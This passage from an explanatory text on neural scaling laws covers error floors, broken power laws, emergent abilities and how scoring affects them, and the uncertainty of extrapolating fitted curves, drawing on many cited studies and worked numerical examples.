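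In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) worked out how architecture could change the slope for convolutional networks and Transformers. They trained networks to predict the last token of sequences generated from an artificial grammar, in which each symbol expands into two others and this repeats for four levels. One version had 16 symbols per level and four possible expansions for each symbol.

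In this version, each further level of the grammar that a network learns cuts the reducible loss to a quarter. Learning a level takes a Transformer 16 times as many examples as the level before, because it has to detect the grammar's effects separately at each position. A convolutional network uses the same weights everywhere, so a rule it learns in one place also works in all the others, and each level takes only four times as many examples. The exponents are therefore

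- Transformer: ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5
- Convolutional network: ln 4 / ln 4 = 1.

The measured curves agreed with both predictions. To check the cause, Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position. Their curve followed the convolutional network's at first, then fell at the Transformer's slower rate, which suggests that the convolutional network's advantage comes from weight sharing. Changing the Transformer's optimiser shifted its curve without changing the slope.

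These exponents describe how error falls with the number of training examples, not with N. The convolutional network's layers also matched the levels of the grammar exactly, an advantage no designer has with real text. In Tay and colleagues' experiments on web text, lightweight convolution improved more slowly with N than the Transformer did. Weight sharing therefore does not give convolution a steeper curve in general, and its benefit depends on whether the same local rules apply throughout the data.

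The slope against N can also depend on whether the network is made wider or deeper. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a simplified Transformer that learns a linear relationship from examples in its input. When the structure of the data varies from one input to the next, width and depth each add a separate power-law term to the loss. Adding layers alone reduces only the depth term, so the loss levels off at a value set partly by the width. Two of these simplified networks with the same N can therefore have different losses, although Kaplan and colleagues found that shape had little effect on real language models.

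## Why do the curves bend even on logarithmic axes?

A pure power law plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, but measured curves rarely stay straight over a wide range of sizes, and some even turn upwards. Curves most often bend because part of the error (the floor) does not depend on N, so they flatten as N grows. They also bend when the smallest networks do little better than guessing, when the training set is too small for the largest ones, or when the rate of improvement changes.

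### How a floor lowers the exponent

The local exponent is the steepness of the curve on logarithmic axes. For y = E + A N^(−α), differentiating log y with respect to log N and reversing the sign gives

local exponent = α × A N^(−α) / (E + A N^(−α)) = α × (y − E) / y.

The local exponent is α times the reducible share of the error. If the error has a floor, this share shrinks as N grows, so the local exponent falls towards zero even though α is constant. Without a floor, the share is always 1 and the line is straight. The invented networks with a 5 percent floor had error rates of 45, 25, 15 and 10 percent. Their α is 0.301, but the local exponents between successive networks are 0.255, 0.222 and 0.176.

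The table shows how much difference this makes on real data from the eight ScaleCNN models. It gives the result of subtracting a floor from each error rate and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the remainder. The last column is the root mean square gap between measured and fitted accuracy.

| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Range of local exponents | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.156 | 0.09–0.23 | 2.1 points |
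| 18% | 0.33 | 0.27–0.37 | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.34–0.49 | 0.2 points |
| 21% | 0.42 | 0.39–0.60 | 0.4 points |

With a floor of 20 percent, the local exponents no longer decline steadily, and the fit's largest error is 0.25 percentage points. That is close to the uncertainty from the random seeds, so most of the bend is gone. A third adjustable constant would improve almost any fit to eight data points, but rarely by a factor of 13.

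If the data are fitted without an error floor, halving the error takes 85 times as many parameters. If the same data are fitted with a 20 percent floor, halving the reducible error (the part above the floor) takes six times as many, but no ScaleCNN of any size would get below 20 percent error.

The exponent is sensitive to the floor because the largest networks are already close to it. Raising the floor from 20 to 21 percent removes 3 percent of the reducible error for the smallest network and 21 percent for the largest. Subtracting the floor also magnifies noise. A change of 0.1 percentage points is 0.4 percent of the largest network's total error but 2 percent of its reducible error, which helps explain the stray local exponent of 0.49 at the top of the range.

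The 20 percent floor is specific to this design, training set and training method. Lower error is possible on CIFAR-100, where the pre-trained EfficientNet-B0 has an error rate of about 12 percent. MobileNetV2 levels off near 30 percent.

The choice of floor can also affect whether a theory of the exponent seems to work. Alnemari and colleagues tested the spectral account, in which the exponent is γ(β − 1). They measured β = 1.45 from the CIFAR-100 images and estimated γ as 0.5, reasoning that capacity grows with width while N grows with the square of width. These values predict an exponent of 0.225. They note that this is higher than the exponent fitted without a floor, but it is also lower than the exponent fitted with a 20 percent floor. Neither comparison is exact, because the theory describes reducible loss rather than error rate.

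Language models show the same effect. Barkeshli and colleagues re-fitted six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and raised the fit's mean squared error almost tenfold. They expect that an exponent of 0.07 published for language models in 2020 is too low for the same reason. They also warn against subtracting an estimated floor and then fitting a line, because the estimate must be extremely accurate where the curve is nearly flat. Fitting all three constants together avoids choosing the floor beforehand, although the floor may still be uncertain given the data.

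### Small networks near random guessing

A plain power law eventually gives very small networks a higher error rate than guessing would, so the real curve has to level off at the guessing rate. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues joined this plateau, the power law and the floor in one formula. They start from the sum

q = A N^(−α) + B D^(−β) + c,

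and convert it into an error rate with

error = ε₀ × q / √(q² + η²),

where ε₀ is the error rate of guessing and η sets where the plateau ends. (The paper writes the second step with a complex number, which comes to the same thing.) When q is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error is close to ε₀. When q is much smaller, the error is about ε₀q/η, which is a power law above a floor of ε₀c/η.

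The plateau multiplies the local exponent by 1 − (error/ε₀)², where ε₀ is the guessing error. A network with 90 percent of the guessing error has only 19 percent of the steepness it would otherwise have, and one with half the guessing error has 75 percent. For ScaleCNN, the factor is 0.65 at the smallest size and 0.94 at the largest. The plateau should therefore flatten the small end of the curve, but the measured curve is steepest there. Including the plateau in the fit raises the ScaleCNN exponent to nearly 0.5 and the floor to between 21 and 22 percent. This fit is about as good as the earlier one, so an exponent is hard to interpret without the full formula it came from.

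Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their formula on six image collections and three text collections, using convolutional networks, LSTMs and Transformers. They varied both the width of each network and the amount of data, which gave 42 to 49 combinations per collection for at most six adjustable constants. On ImageNet and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the mean and standard deviation of the relative error were below 2 percent when they fitted all sizes. They stayed below 5 percent when the fit used only networks up to a sixteenth of full size and at most an eighth of the data. (These are relative errors, so 5 percent of an error rate of 24 percent is 1.2 points.)

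The extrapolation fails when the small networks are still on the guessing plateau, because their results contain almost no information about the slope. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the same training settings at every size, so their results do not show what would happen if the settings were tuned for each network. They chose the function that joins the plateau to the power law for convenience and do not claim that it is the true relationship.

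### Too little data for the network's size

With a fixed training set, the data term B D^(−β) is part of the floor. More data lowers the floor, so a power law fitted without one will have a higher exponent on a larger training set, even if the true α is the same.

The same formula gives a rough limit on useful size. Suppose a designer stops enlarging the network once the data term is T times the parameter term. Setting B D^(−β) = T A N^(−α) gives

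N = (T A / B)^(1/α) × D^(β/α).

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents for language models, ten times as much text raises this limit 6.7-fold.

Čadež and Kim (2025), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression*, measured how strongly the apparent exponent can depend on the training set. They simulated a magnetic material made of two slightly twisted layers and trained networks to infer the simulation's settings from images of the magnetisation. One setting, J, is how strongly neighbouring atoms within a layer interact. The networks were fully connected, with three hidden layers and roughly 80,000 to 10 million parameters, and the loss was the mean squared error. Training sets ranged from 224 to 114,688 examples, and they averaged each result over about 20 training runs.

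The exponent of the loss for J against N rose from 0.22 to 0.99 as the training set grew. A tenfold larger network has 40 percent less loss at the lower exponent and 90 percent less at the higher one. For a third setting, the strength of the material's preference for one magnetic direction, the exponent rose unevenly and only from about 0.2 to 0.4. For both settings, the results from the two largest training sets did not fit a power law well, and Čadež and Kim left them out. A data-dependent floor would explain the trend for J, but they fitted plain power laws and did not test that explanation.

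### Broken power laws

Even the three-term formula, a power law in both N and D plus a floor, may be too simple. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted 240 of the language-model runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' study and found that a small neural network predicted held-out losses with little more than half the formula's squared error. When they fitted loss against D separately for each model size, most of the exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the formula allows only one value.

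Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula whose slope can change. With one break, it is

y = a + b N^(−c₀) × (1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

When N is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, and the part of the curve above the floor a falls with exponent c₀. When N is far above d, the bracket is close to (N/d)^(−c₁), and the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The curve gets steeper after the break if c₁ is positive and flatter if it is negative. A larger f makes the change more gradual. Going from one-tenth to nine-tenths of the change in slope takes 81^f times as many parameters, which is a factor of 81 for f = 1 but only 1.6 for f = 0.1. Each further break adds another bracket with its own three constants. The formula also works with training-set size or compute in place of N.

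A power law above a floor is a special case of this formula, because

E + A N^(−α) = A N^(−α) × (1 + (N/d)^α), with d = (A/E)^(1/α).

The right-hand side is a broken power law with no floor and a single, very gradual break. For ScaleCNN, with a floor of 20 percent, the break is centred near 117,000 parameters, where the reducible error is also 20 percent. Going from one-tenth to nine-tenths of the change in slope would take about an 87,000-fold increase in parameters. The eight networks cover only a 216-fold range, so they show only part of the bend. Over that range, a break that ended in a shallow slope instead of a flat line could look much the same. Eight points are also few for fitting a formula with six constants.

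Other researchers use simpler formulas for a changing slope. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss against compute as a floor plus two power laws:

L = a + b C^(−c) + e C^(−f).

If b and e are positive, the term with the smaller exponent gradually dominates the sum, and the curve can only get flatter. A floor is the extreme case, a term with an exponent of zero. The formula of Caballero and colleagues can also describe curves that get steeper, which some tasks require. For example, when a network learns to add four-digit numbers, its performance changes slowly at first and then improves quickly.

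Caballero and colleagues compared their broken power law with four simpler formulas on 72 image-classification curves and 20 language curves. They fitted each formula to the smaller scales and tested it on larger ones. The broken power law was the most accurate on 69 percent of the image curves and 75 percent of the language curves, while the next best formulas led on 14 and 10 percent. These curves plot performance against training-set size, so they are only indirect evidence about N. The extra flexibility did not always help, since a plain power law extrapolated better on five curves for Caltech101, a small image collection.

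### Breaks beyond the data

The main objection to broken power laws is that results from smaller networks may not show that a break is coming. Caballero and colleagues demonstrate this problem with four-digit addition. The curve gets steeper at around 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate it accurately only when the fit included training sets of at least 720, even though each point averaged over 1,000 runs. When they instead fitted noiseless points generated from the formula, they still needed points up to about 415.

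Before a sharp break, the bracket in the formula is almost exactly 1, so widely different values of c₁ and d produce the same curve, and averaging cannot separate them. Caballero and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies well beyond the data, and that points far below a sharp break are often useless for predicting what comes after it. A good fit to small networks is therefore evidence about larger ones only if no such break lies between them. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also treats single-curve forecasts from these formulas as inherently uncertain.

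A later formula, from *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), lets N, training-set size, training steps and settings such as the learning rate vary together. The position of a break can depend on a product of powers of several quantities, so a break in N may move when the training set grows. The formula also includes floors set by each quantity, a ceiling at the level of guessing, and terms that let performance get worse through overfitting or a badly chosen setting.

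This formula gave the best extrapolation on 61 percent of 23 image tasks and 89 percent of 9 language tasks. The three-term formula and a version adjusted for repeated data were never the best. On the runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' study, its extrapolated losses were typically off by about 0.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the three-term formula.

The other competitors were reduced versions of the new formula. One was a plain broken power law in several variables, which can match any smooth curve just as closely if it has enough breaks. It did best on 9 percent of the image tasks and none of the language tasks. The full formula's advantage therefore comes from building in floors, ceilings and overfitting, not from greater flexibility. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues also found that the formula still can't predict beyond a break unless the data reach close enough to it.

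### Curves that rise again

Sometimes a larger network is less accurate, as with the Vision Transformers pre-trained on ImageNet alone. No power law can describe this, with or without a floor, because the slope of E + A N^(−α) is −αA N^(−α−1), which is negative at every size. Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula has the same limitation by design, although they note that error eventually increased with size in their experiments, at a point that varied between data sets.

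Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, add a term for overfitting:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c N^γ/D^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which is ln 100, or 4.61, for a classifier with 100 classes. D counts different training examples, and T counts every example seen, including repeats. As h grows, the loss approaches L₀, so this formula also has a guessing plateau. The last part of h grows with N and shrinks with D. With unlimited training, the b term vanishes, and setting the derivative of h to zero gives the best size:

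N = (αa D^δ / (γc))^(1/(α+γ)).

Beyond a certain size, extra parameters raise the loss. For fully connected networks trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters. The loss reported is the lowest reached during each run, so stopping training early would not have removed the larger networks' disadvantage.

Bryant and Liu compared their formula with five others on nine sets of runs. They tested each set twice, once holding out the runs with the most compute and once holding out those with the most data. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests. It also beat a broken power law with two breaks in at least 95 percent of resampled fits in every test. But that comparison favours their formula, because the broken power law had to combine size, data and compute into a single number, and so gave the same prediction for any two runs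 that shared that number. They did not test the unified formula, which came out in the same month.

In double descent, the error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit every training example. A common explanation is that a network of this size has very few ways to fit the examples and must distort its predictions to match their noise, while a larger network can fit them more smoothly. A broken power law can follow the whole pattern with two breaks, one where the curve turns up and one where it turns down again. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues fitted this form to published results for translation Transformers of increasing width, and it accurately predicted the results at the widths they had held out.

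Bryant and Liu's formula allows only one turn, so it cannot describe double descent. They did not see double descent in their own experiments, and suggest this may be because they used the lowest loss from each run, which tends to remove the peak, or because a narrow peak fell between the sizes they tested. ScaleCNN's accuracy also rose with every increase in network size. Alnemari and colleagues measured it at the end of training, which would not hide a peak, but each network was 1.75 to 3.7 times as large as the one before, so they could still have missed a narrow one.

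Calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, did rise and then fall for the same networks. It was 0.013 for the smallest ScaleCNN, 0.110 at 1.2 million parameters and 0.082 for the largest.

Some curves follow none of these patterns. In the magnet study, the networks also estimated the twist angle between the two layers. The loss for this angle generally fell as the networks grew, but so irregularly that Čadež and Kim found no power law in N, although the images and network designs were the same as for J. The angle's loss did follow a power law in training-set size over much of the range. Part of the irregularity may come from the use of 32-bit numbers, which cannot reliably resolve losses below about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. Čadež and Kim attribute the fluctuations in the angle's loss on large training sets to this limit. The curves for J were irregular in a simpler way.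 With only 224 or 448 training examples, the loss levelled off and then rose slightly for the largest networks.

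## Why can accuracy jump or level off while loss falls smoothly?

A curve can also bend because of how a test is scored. Most benchmarks turn a network's probabilities into right and wrong answers, so equal improvements in loss don't give equal improvements in accuracy. Accuracy can stay near zero over a wide range of network sizes, climb quickly and then level off while the loss follows a single power law.

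### Answers with several tokens

Suppose an answer is k tokens long and the network gets credit only if every token is right. With a loss of L per token, each correct token has a probability of about e^(−L). If the tokens are independent, the probability of getting all of them right is

accuracy = (e^(−L))^k = e^(−kL).

With k = 10, losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 give accuracies of 0.7, 37 and 61 percent. If the loss follows a power law, L = A N^(−α), then

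accuracy = e^(−kA N^(−α)).

The table applies this to an invented family whose loss per token halves with each tenfold increase in N, so α is 0.301.

| N | Loss per token | Accuracy, one-token answers | Accuracy, ten-token answers | Average wrong tokens out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.8 | 44.9% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 100 million | 0.4 | 67.0% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| 1 billion | 0.2 | 81.9% | 13.5% | 1.8 |
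| 10 billion | 0.1 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 1.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.05 | 95.1% | 60.7% | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.025 | 97.5% | 77.9% | 0.2 |

On ten-token answers, the first tenfold increase in N adds less than 2 points of accuracy, while the fourth adds 24. On one-token answers, the gains shrink from the start, and the last halving of the loss adds only 2.4 points.

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against log N. If u = kA N^(−α) is the total loss on the answer, accuracy is e^(−u). A small increase in ln N lowers u by α × u times that increase, so accuracy rises at a rate of α × u × e^(−u) per unit of ln N. The curve is steepest when u = 1, where accuracy is 1/e, or about 37 percent.

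Longer answers move the curve to the right by a factor of k^(1/α) but do not make it steeper on this axis. Accuracy then stays near zero over more of the plot, which makes the later rise look more sudden, though it is still gradual. Raising accuracy from 1 to 90 percent requires a 44-fold fall in u, which takes about 280,000 times as many parameters at α = 0.301. A tenfold increase in N would be enough only if α were about 1.6. The formula therefore explains a long stretch of near-zero scores better than a leap to near-perfect ones.

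The assumption that tokens are independent matters less than it might seem, because language-model loss normally scores each token given the correct earlier tokens. Multiplying those probabilities gives the exact chance that a network sampling from its own predictions will produce the whole answer. Assuming that all questions are equally hard can cause larger errors. If half the questions had a loss of 0 per token and half had 0.2, the average would be 0.1, but accuracy on ten-token answers would be 57 percent instead of 37. The formula also sets no lower limit on loss. If the loss could not fall below 0.05 per token, accuracy on ten-token answers would never exceed 61 percent.

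Some real benchmarks fit this form. Since −ln(accuracy) = kL, if loss follows a power law, so does −ln(accuracy). *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports such a relation between log accuracy and training compute at a fixed number of training tokens per parameter.

### Multiple choice and logistic curves

On a multiple-choice test, guessing sets the lower end of the curve, which is 25 percent with four options. Wrong labels can set the upper end. If 5 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a network that always gives the true answer scores about 95 percent. Researchers often describe the rise between two such levels with a logistic curve:

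accuracy = g + (c − g) / (1 + e^(−s(log N − m))),

where g is the guessing level, c the ceiling, m the midpoint and s the steepness. With g = 25 and c = 95 percent, accuracy is 60 percent at the midpoint.

The logistic curve is popular because it stays between two limits and its constants are easy to interpret. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a similar curve to the share of successful attempts against the logarithm of compute, and reports more stable fits than with a power law. However, the derivation above leads to a different curve, which is steepest at 37 percent of its height rather than halfway up like the symmetrical logistic.

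Multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger network raises the probability of the correct option from 0.2 to 0.3 and the probability of a wrong option from 0.1 to 0.4. The loss on the correct option falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but the network now picks the wrong option.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect with five families of language models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40 percent when they divided the correct option's probability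 by the total for all the options, and it fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong.

### A straight line through the middle

The middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight, so a log-linear fit can look excellent there. In the invented family, a line fitted to the four accuracies on ten-token answers from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters has an R² of 0.995 and rises 21.7 points per tenfold increase in N. It comes within 2.6 points of all four accuracies.

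Outside that range, the straight line soon becomes inaccurate. It gives an accuracy of −7 percent at 100 million parameters, where the formula gives 1.8 percent, and 101 percent at 10 trillion, where the formula gives 88 percent. A researcher who had tested only the four middle sizes would see little sign that the curve bends at either end.

By contrast, a line fitted to the smallest networks underestimates the accuracy of larger ones. The first two networks gain 1.8 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters, so a line through them predicts about 7 percent accuracy at 100 billion parameters instead of 61 percent. Anyone relying on that line would see the later rise as a sudden new ability.

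### Are abrupt abilities real?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance until models reached a certain scale, then rose well above it. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, but needed 175 billion for four- and five-digit numbers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing.

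These thresholds can vary for the same task. Chinchilla did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. Wei and colleagues note that better data can also lower the model size at which an ability appears.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. They tested the derivation above on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. In two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy on the longer answers appeared to jump. But when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that need correcting, performance improved smoothly.

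Small test sets had also hidden some of the smaller models' progress. A network with 0.03 percent accuracy gets about one question in 3,000 right, so it will probably score zero on a test of a few hundred questions. With more test questions, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance. Wide gaps between model sizes also make the rise look more like a jump. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and under the formula with α = 0.301, accuracy can rise by up to 35 points in one such step.

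They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks with 39 preferred scoring methods. More than 92 percent of the jumps in an earlier hand-compiled list appeared under two methods, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing credit for multiple choice. For LaMDA, a Google model family, jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer.

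The same researchers also created jumps on purpose. The accuracy of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits rose smoothly with N, but appeared to jump when a network got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. Scoring can therefore produce a jump without any abrupt change in the network. The experiment does not show that every jump arises this way, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

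### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring explains the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved while accuracy was still near chance. But they called scoring without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", partly because accuracy also jumped on classification tasks, where the answer has no intermediate steps. Those tasks do not rule out an effect of the metric, because multiple-choice scoring also gives no partial credit.

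A smoother score may also measure something less useful. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 has an edit distance of only one digit from the correct answer but is wrong by 7,000. Edit distance can therefore improve gradually while the network remains useless for addition. It may be the better score for forecasting, but exact accuracy is closer to what a user needs.

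In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report stronger evidence for real thresholds. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them throughout training on 12 tasks. Models with equal loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tasks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval and two versions of the GSM8K maths problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

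Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. Before that threshold, the Brier score improved only towards 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25 percent. The models were spreading probability more evenly across the options but not getting better at identifying the correct one.

If an ability requires a loss below η, and loss follows E + A N^(−α) for a fixed training set, the model needs

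N > (A / (η − E))^(1/α).

The closer the threshold η is to the floor E, the larger the model must be to pass it. With α = 0.34, halving the gap multiplies the required size by 7.7. More training data lowers E, so a smaller model can pass the threshold.

Du and colleagues found that performance began to climb gradually once the loss fell below a threshold. Part of this threshold may come from learning the test format, since a model that can work out the answer must still pick the right letter. The researchers did not rescore the maths problems with a smoother measure.

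Random variation between training runs can also make accuracy jump. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used hundreds of random seeds to train small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. If 30 percent of runs score 90 percent and the rest score zero, the average is 27 percent, although no run scores close to that.

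As the Transformers grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. But a plot with one run per size could jump when a successful run followed a failed one, while other seeds could give a fairly smooth line. Successful and failed runs still formed two separate groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The first successes, however, appeared suddenly, at three layers or two attention heads, well before most runs succeeded.

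They found the same split in a language model with 500 million parameters after resetting its last attention layer and output layer and training it further with 80 random seeds. About 10 percent of the new training data came from MMLU. Some runs scored near zero on MMLU because they failed to answer in the required format, while others scored at least as well as random guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all runs scored around the level of random guessing or higher. These experiments used toy networks and partly reset models, so they do not show how often large models trained from scratch vary in this way.

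### Nine language tasks predicted from small models

Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, tested whether small Transformers could predict the scores of a larger one. They trained eight networks with one to eight layers, starting from about 10,000 parameters, then trained each further on nine language tasks. For each task, they fitted a power law to 1 minus the score and used it to predict a 12-layer network, BERT-Base. It had 85 million parameters, 14 times as many as the largest network in the fit. (N excludes word embeddings.)

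| Task | R² of the fit | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, finding answers in a passage | 0.998 | 89.3 | 88.0 |
| MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 0.971 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 0.965 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| SST-2, positive or negative film reviews | 0.951 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| RACE, reading exams | 0.916 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
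| CoLA, grammatical sentences | 0.845 | 30.5 | 36.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, some questions have no answer | 0.797 | 68.5 | 77.6 |
| MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same | 0.763 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 0.749 | 70.8 | 71.5 |

Scores are out of 100, though not all are accuracies. On the four tasks with an R² of at least 0.95, every prediction was within 3 percent of the measured score. The relative error is larger when calculated on the shortfall from a perfect score. On SQuAD 1.1, the fit predicted a shortfall of 10.7 points, but the actual shortfall was 12.0, so the prediction was off by 11 percent. The paper's text describes seven of the nine predictions as over-optimistic, but its table shows that those seven were below the measured scores.

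A high R² was a useful guide here, but it did not reliably indicate a small forecasting error. BoolQ had the lowest R² but one of the best predictions, because its scores varied little and stayed fairly close to the 62 percent that a network gets by always giving the more common answer.

Some of the smallest networks did no better than guessing. On MRPC, only networks with at least four layers did clearly better than chance. Leaving out the one-layer networks cut the prediction error for RACE from 9.2 to 4.5 percent. Ivgi and colleagues also had to tune the training settings separately for each network size. Settings chosen for BERT-Base made the smaller networks perform worse, which made the curves too steep on several tasks and the predictions too high.

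### How often can benchmark accuracy be predicted?

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined a larger set of 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, accuracy got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose abruptly. They counted a task as predictable only if accuracy formed a nearly straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, so some of the other 28 might fit an S-shaped curve.

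Results also depended on the experimental set-up. Performance on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used more answer choices and different models. Performance on BoolQ showed no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but showed one over a wider range. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

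Loss predicts ability better when models are trained on the same text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that such models have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes or architectures differ. The relation between loss and ability still varies by task and sometimes changes direction. One exception is the adapted LSTM of Danieli and colleagues, which did worse than a Transformer on science questions despite similar perplexity.

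In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves of accuracy against loss for 66 tasks, using training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Even with the true loss at each later point, the predictions were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. The error was about four times as large on model families outside the fit as on new random seeds of the same models.

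They also trained a neural network to predict accuracy from the first 20 percent of a run, using past accuracies and the probabilities of individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 points. A version without any loss information beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten benchmarks they list separately, probably partly because it used earlier accuracies from the same run, which the logistic curve did not.

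Forecasts are hardest when the small models score near zero, because almost any S-shaped curve fits two such scores. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues give an extreme example from AIME, a mathematics competition. A logistic curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100 percent for the version with 32 billion parameters, but that model scored 12 percent.

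They make the questions easier by showing the model part of a worked solution. Small models then score above zero, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, H. They fit one logistic curve to all the results, with β₁ log N + β₂H + β₃ in the exponent, and set H to zero to predict accuracy without help. The ratio β₁/β₂ is the increase in H that has the same effect as a tenfold increase in N.

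This method cut the median forecasting error from 21 to 4.3 percentage points across three benchmarks and beat the ordinary logistic fit in 17 of the 19 comparisons in the main results. Those comparisons exclude families in which every model already scored above zero without hints, where an ordinary fit should do better. The method also requires either a correct worked solution to each problem or a stronger model to guide the answers.

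Averaging repeated training runs also reduced forecasting error. For one family, van Adrichem and colleagues used a stronger model to guide the answers and averaged three runs at nearly every scale. The mean forecasting error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points with a single run at each scale.

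## How far can a fitted curve be trusted beyond the data?

Averaging repeated runs makes each measurement more reliable, but a forecast also depends on the choice of curve. Curves that fit the data almost equally well give similar predictions near the data but can diverge widely farther out, and the standard fitting methods return only one of them.

The table extends five fits to the eight ScaleCNN networks. The largest network has 4.7 million parameters and an accuracy of 75.3 percent.

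| Formula | Typical miss on the eight networks | Forecast at 47 million | Forecast at 474 million | N needed for 78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in log N | 3.2 points | 92.6% | 106% | 3.9 million |
| Power law, no floor | 2.1 points | 83.8% | 88.7% | 6.6 million |
| Power law, 18% floor | 0.7 points | 79.0% | 80.6% | 21 million |
| Power law, 20% floor | 0.2 points | 78.0% | 79.2% | 45 million |
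| Power law, 21% floor | 0.4 points | 77.5% | 78.4% | 118 million |

The three fits with a floor stay within about 2 points of each other even at 100 times the largest size. But their estimates of the network size needed to reach 78 percent differ almost sixfold. When a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in size. Forecasts of the size or compute needed for a given accuracy are therefore much less certain than forecasts of the accuracy at a given size.

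### Squares, logarithms and the Huber loss

Least squares on raw error rates gives a one-point miss the same weight at every network size, which suits data whose scatter is equally large at every size. Least squares on the logarithms of the error rates weighs misses by percentage, which suits data whose scatter shrinks along with the error rate. For ScaleCNN, the plain power law has an exponent of 0.156 when fitted to logarithms and 0.172 when fitted to raw error rates. The raw fit is steeper because it reduces the large miss at the smallest network. At 474 million parameters, the logarithmic fit predicts an error rate of 11.3 percent and the raw fit predicts 10.0 percent.

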